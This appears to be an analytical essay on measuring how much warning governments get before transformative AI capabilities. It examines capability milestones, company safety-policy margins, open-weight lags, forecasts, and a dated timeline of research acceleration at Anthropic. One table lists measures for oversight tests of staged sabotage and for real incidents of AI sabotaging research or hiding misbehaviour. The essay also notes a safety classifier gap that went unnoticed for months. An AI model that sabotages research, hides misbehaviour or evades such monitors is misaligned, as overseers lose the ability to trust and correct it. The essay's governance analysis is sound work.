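MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some of these problems can wait for superintelligent AI that is on people's side, which might solve them, but they think others can't. New weapons or an AI-assisted seizure of power might come before any AI that people could trust to help. Other problems can be solved only early. For example, countries may agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead in AI, but the eventual winner would have little reason to sign. Reforming a slow institution takes years, so people have to begin before they need the result.

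A problem can wait if it will arise only after trustworthy AI exists, if waiting doesn't rule out any solutions, and if the response can then be quick. Detailed tax rules for an economy run mostly by AI probably meet these conditions, but an agreement about who may control the most powerful systems does not.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend early steps such as spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and starting to design rules for new questions, such as the rights of digital beings. They also want governments to remove bureaucratic obstacles to officials using advanced AI. This could shorten response time directly, though legislatures and courts would still have to deliberate at human speed. Teaching decision-makers about an intelligence explosion beforehand would shorten recognition delay. These last two steps cost little and would be useful even if progress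 were slow, while detailed rules for digital beings are more likely to need rewriting once people know what such beings are like.

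## How lead time could be measured

In the running example, the 24 months of lead time and the 9 months that officials take to recognise the sign are both illustrative. Measuring either one requires choosing a start event and an end event that can both be dated. World output is easy to observe, but on Christiano's output-doubling test it moves too late to help much. The table compares five measures that could move sooner.

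| Measure | What starts the clock | What stops it | Who can date both | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval between capability milestones | An AI system passes a lower milestone | An AI system passes a higher one | Anyone who can test the best models | The best model may be secret, or too good for the tests |
| Margin in a company's safety policy | A model reaches the alert level | A model reaches the danger level | The company and any reviewers it admits | The company can move either level |
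| Time to wide availability | Somebody first demonstrates a capability | Anybody can use it without safeguards | Mostly the public | One user may do serious harm long before the clock stops |
| Foreseeability | Influential people give a capability a real chance | The capability arrives | Anyone, if people record their forecasts | Few officials record theirs |
| Research automation | AI's role in research starts to grow | AI progress speeds up | The company | Many of the figures move only after the automation has happened |

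### The interval between two milestones

Davidson's interval, from AI that could do 20% of jobs to AI that could do all of them, is one measure of lead time, but nobody can say exactly when AI passes 20%. METR's time horizons give dates that people can check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The horizon therefore doubled four times in about 14 months, or once every three and a half months, which matches the rate *METR Time Horizons* gives for recent models.

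Suppose an official in early 2025 had treated one-hour tasks as the warning sign and 16-hour tasks as the danger. METR's published trend at the time showed task length doubling every seven months, so the official would have expected 28 months of lead time, one month more than the usual 27 for recognition and response. The actual lead time was 14 months, so the response would have finished 13 months late.

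Even this interval has an uncertain end date. The figure for Mythos Preview is a minimum, and METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, already included 16 hours. AI may have passed the mark in February or earlier, perhaps in a model that a company had not yet released.

A bigger weakness is that the 16-hour time horizon is only a round number, and its meaning for safety is unknown. Milestones that matter more, such as the AI Futures Project's automated coder and Superhuman AI Researcher, have no agreed test, so nobody could date them with the same confidence. Officials therefore have to choose between an interval they can measure fairly well and one whose meaning is obvious but whose start would be disputed.

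### The margin in company safety policies

Some safety policies set an alert level below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, to give the company time to prepare. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so a company that doubles both its computing power and the efficiency of its training has increased its effective compute fourfold. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. Google later defined an alert threshold as a test result indicating that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

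These margins are distances in capability, so the time they provide depends on pace. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes convenient numbers for a worked example. If compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Progress at double that rate would fit two such years into one, for growth of 81-fold. The time that a margin lasts is

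**months = 12 × log(margin) ÷ log(growth in effective compute per year)**

| Margin in effective compute | Ninefold growth a year | 1.9 times that pace | Twice that pace (81-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 7.6 months | 4.0 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold | 9.8 months | 5.2 months | 4.9 months |

The company also loses part of the margin between tests. Suppose it sets the alert at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger appears, and tests after every fourfold increase. A model just below the alert level passes, and by the next test its successor is only a 1.5-fold increase away from the danger. That leaves 2.2 months at the old pace and 1.1 months at the doubled one. Testing only after every sixfold increase would leave no time.

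Tests at fixed dates have the opposite problem, because more progress happens between them as the pace rises. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months. At the doubled pace, a model could cross a sixfold margin between two reports six months apart. The company also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. This would remove much of the delay, provided the company makes that determination promptly.

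Anthropic has largely given up numerical margins. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still let it release a model under existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It now relies on written arguments about risk, which are more flexible but harder to convert into a lead time in months.

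Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as met under either of two conditions. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Because an expected doubling counts, Anthropic could declare the threshold met before the doubling shows up in finished models. The company says earlier thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible, but its policy sets none.

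A company can also change its baseline. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's threshold, which compared a single year with two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate. The July version uses the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI. This is a better test of whether AI caused a speedup, because Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90% in 2024, when AI was contributing little to research. The new threshold is also harder to meet, so readings from before and after the change are not comparable.

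Comparisons between companies are no easier, because their thresholds differ. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024. Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Even if the three companies built identical models at the same time, they could issue their warnings in different years.

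### From first demonstration to wide availability

The public can misuse a capable system only after getting access to it, so the time between demonstration and wide availability is a lead time for some dangers. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations when it announced the model in April 2026. By 25 June, Anthropic (2026) had published a system card (its standard report on a new model) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one underlying model. Anthropic later called Fable 5 its most capable general-access model. If Fable 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the public waited no more than 11 weeks.

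The answer is different for the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic released Fable with biological safeguards, and in November it still limited the newest Mythos model to vetted organisations, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Seven months after the first demonstration, the public could use the general ability but could not get the least restricted version from Anthropic. Anyone measuring this interval has to decide whether it ends when the public can use the general ability or when they can use the least restricted version.

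Some models may never be released, which would leave no release date from which to calculate lead time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release the internal model it called Model 2, which seemed more powerful than Mythos. Outsiders knew the model existed only because the company had disclosed it.

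Restrictions also stop working once somebody else publishes an equally capable open-weight model, because anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and train away its safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in October 2025 that they were about three months behind on average. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview, a three-month lag would have ended in July 2026 and a 12-month lag would end in April 2027. Officials who first heard of the capability in April 2026 and needed 27 months would be two years late with the three-month lag and 15 months late with the 12-month lag. Both estimates predate Mythos Preview and leave out models that companies had not released.

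The lag also depends on who speeds up. Suppose that open-weight models are three months behind when the leading company doubles its pace for a year. If open-weight developers also double their pace, perhaps by copying the leader's methods, the gap in ability stays the same, but they need only a month and a half to reach the leader's present level. If they continue at the old pace, they end the year 15 months behind. So faster progress at one company could lengthen this kind of warning while shortening every other kind.

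That extra time would help defenders. A software company with early access to a restricted model could find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers had a similar model. The extra time would not help if the developer lost control of the model internally.

### Whether influential people saw it coming

A capability counts as foreseeable here if, a year before it arrived, people with influence gave it a real chance of arriving within the year. If most of them, weighted by their influence, thought it very unlikely, it came as a surprise, even if other people had published many warnings. This measure has the advantage of including whether influential people recognized the signs. A time horizon can double repeatedly without any minister noticing, but a minister who gives a capability a 30% chance has already partly accepted what the signs mean.

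Recorded forecasts could turn this into a score. Suppose that people with 60% of the influence over a decision gave a capability a 2% chance, people with 25% gave it 10%, and people with 15% gave it 40%. The capability fails the test because those with most of the influence thought it would almost certainly not happen, even though the weighted average of 9.7% suggests moderate awareness. A score should therefore report both the average and the share of influence held by people whose forecasts were above some cut-off, such as 10%.

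Many existing forecasts cover longer periods, but it is possible to convert them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median forecast in November 2025, a 60% chance of AI at least helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, comes to about 6% a year if the chance was the same each year:

**1 − (1 − 0.6)^(1/15) ≈ 0.06**

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten months later. The median expert had given this a 6% chance, so the result counts as foreseeable with a cut-off of 5% but not with one of 10%. The experts may also have expected most of that chance to fall in later years, which would put their first-year estimate below 6%.

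A good score must also count false alarms. A forecaster who gives every imaginable capability a 40% chance will never look surprised. If those forecasts are well calibrated, about 40% of the capabilities should arrive by the forecast date, but we can't check this using a record of only the capabilities that did arrive.

Getting forecasts from the right people is harder. The panels and prediction sites that publish probabilities consist mostly of researchers and hobbyists, while legislators and agency heads rarely give a number. A government could ask its senior officials for confidential forecasts once a year and publish only the aggregate results. It would need to ask about the pace of research as well as finished capabilities. METR asked outside forecasters about both in a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

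The speed-up at Anthropic would probably fail the test for most influential people outside the company, since it exceeded what even METR's team and Ryan Greenblatt had expected. Anthropic was better prepared. McCandlish wrote in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the company began the process with METR earlier in 2026 because it expected progress to keep accelerating. But that expectation cannot be scored without a published date or probability.

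### Fourteen measures of research automation

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 ways to track how much AI research AI systems are doing and whether people can still oversee it. The last column of the table shows how sensitive they think each measure would be for the company, which affects how likely outsiders are to see it.

| Measure | What it tracks | Who would collect it | Sensitivity |
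|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Whether AI can do tasks such as replicating papers or choosing ideas | Companies and outside testers | Low |
| Comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Companies and outside researchers | Low to moderate |
| Oversight tests | Share of staged sabotage that a company's monitoring catches | Companies | Low to moderate |
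| Misalignment tests | How prone models are to deceive, cheat or sabotage | Companies and outside testers | Low to moderate |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Companies or outside researchers | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | Productivity gains that researchers report | Companies | Low |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Companies, with confidential reports to governments | High |
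| Researchers' time | Shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Companies | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI's work | Share of outputs with errors, at each level of human review | Companies | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Companies, with confidential reports to governments | Moderate to high |
| Staff numbers and performance | Whether fewer researchers do the work, and how widely their output varies | Companies, with outside estimates | Moderate to high |
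| Use of compute | Division between training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers | Companies, with confidential reports to governments and outside estimates | High |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Companies, with confidential reports to governments | Moderate |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Companies | Moderate to high |

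Test scores and comparisons with people should change first, because AI has to be able to do research before a company can hand research over to it. Permission lists would probably change next, when managers decide to let AI start training runs or alter important code on its own. As agents take up the work, companies would probably use more compute internally, and researchers would probably spend more time checking results. Compute efficiency would improve faster only after the additional research succeeded.

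Staff numbers at AI companies could be the last indicator to change, and they could rise before they fall. People become more valuable while they do the few tasks that AI cannot, so a company might hire more researchers until shortly before it needed hardly any. An official who waited for layoffs could get almost no warning.

Test scores are the earliest indicator, but the tests mostly cover software engineering, and models can quickly reach the top of them. Claude Opus 4.6 had done so on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests by February 2026, and models had done so on the company's best research tests by August. Test scores therefore became less informative just as research was speeding up.

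Other measures can change for reasons unrelated to automation. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on research, including $8 billion on compute, so its capital share is 80%. If it doubles its spending on compute to run a larger experiment and changes nothing else, the share rises to 89%, although people do the same work as before. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. They would worry, for example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in its work.

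Even a full set of measures could miss the most important change, because automating the last essential task, such as choosing the direction of research, could speed up progress enormously while most of the measures barely changed.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a willing company can collect much of this information, since METR received figures even on staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a sudden acceleration at a single company. Officials would also need outsiders to check the numbers, because a company that feared intervention might understate how much it had automated.

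### The acceleration at Anthropic, date by date

The events at Anthropic are recent and well enough documented to measure a real recognition delay.

| Date | Event | Months since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Benchmark scores begin to rise faster, on METR's later estimate | 0 |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, well above the earlier trend | 6 |
| May 2026 | METR criticises the company's analysis of risks from automated research | 7 |
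| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic reports signs of acceleration but judges its threshold not met | 10 |
| 5 November 2026 | METR publishes its finding that the pace has roughly doubled | 13 |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic states that it has met the threshold | 13 |

In May, METR had already raised the most important possibility, that progress could accelerate before full automation. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and it asked the company to report evidence that would show a change earlier. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models under review was very low. It had identified a gap in Anthropic's argument but did not claim that the acceleration had already begun.

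Anthropic repeatedly concluded that it was below the threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, it wrote that the model did not cross that threshold. After the August risk report, it described Claude Fable 5.1's effect on the speed of internal research as in line with current trends. This was ambiguous reassurance, because the trend had become steeper. By late September, according to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

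On the day METR published its report, its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Anthropic agreed five days later in an amended S-1, the document companies file in the United States before selling shares to the public. It based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

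If METR's date is the right starting point, the recognition delay is about 13 months, from October 2025 to 10 November 2026. Other starting dates are defensible.

| Starting date | Reason for choosing it | Delay until 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Progress across the industry sped up, according to Epoch AI | 31 months |
| October 2025 | METR's estimate of the change at Anthropic | 13 months |
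| 7 April 2026 | A model far above the trend became public | 7 months |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic itself reported signs of acceleration | 3 months |

The April 2024 date is the weakest for this purpose because that change was industry-wide and Epoch AI linked it to reasoning models. METR could identify the October 2025 date only in hindsight, because one or two high scores in late 2025 could have been chance. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the early acceleration. If so, the kind of acceleration that Anthropic's threshold describes began later. And if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, part of the change was a return to normal.

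April 2026 is probably the fairest starting date for an outsider, and October 2025 is better for somebody with access to the company's internal scores. Counting 13 months of warning from October is still likely to be too generous for the insider, who needed a few months of data before the change stood out.

The end of the period is uncertain too. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected to happen. If the rule had required an observed doubling, the period might not have ended yet. The end date also reflects when one company accepted the evidence. Governments may take longer to accept it, since a company's statement in a share prospectus does not commit any official to a view.

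The declaration has consequences under Anthropic's policy, but it does not automatically stop development. Once a model meets the threshold, any risk report that covers it and leaves out important information must go to an outside reviewer. The company also plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for security threats and misbehaviour. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too.

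According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), another delay came to light in August, when Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, though a fault in a safeguard should have been easier to detect than a change in the pace of AI progress.

If the officials in the example took 13 months to recognise the sign instead of 9, they would finish their response seven months late at the original pace. At METR's estimate of the new pace, they would have 12.6 months of lead time, so they would still be debating the evidence when the capability arrived. With the seven-month delay that starts from Mythos Preview, they would accept the evidence five and a half months before the capability arrived, but the response takes 18 months, so they would finish about a year late.
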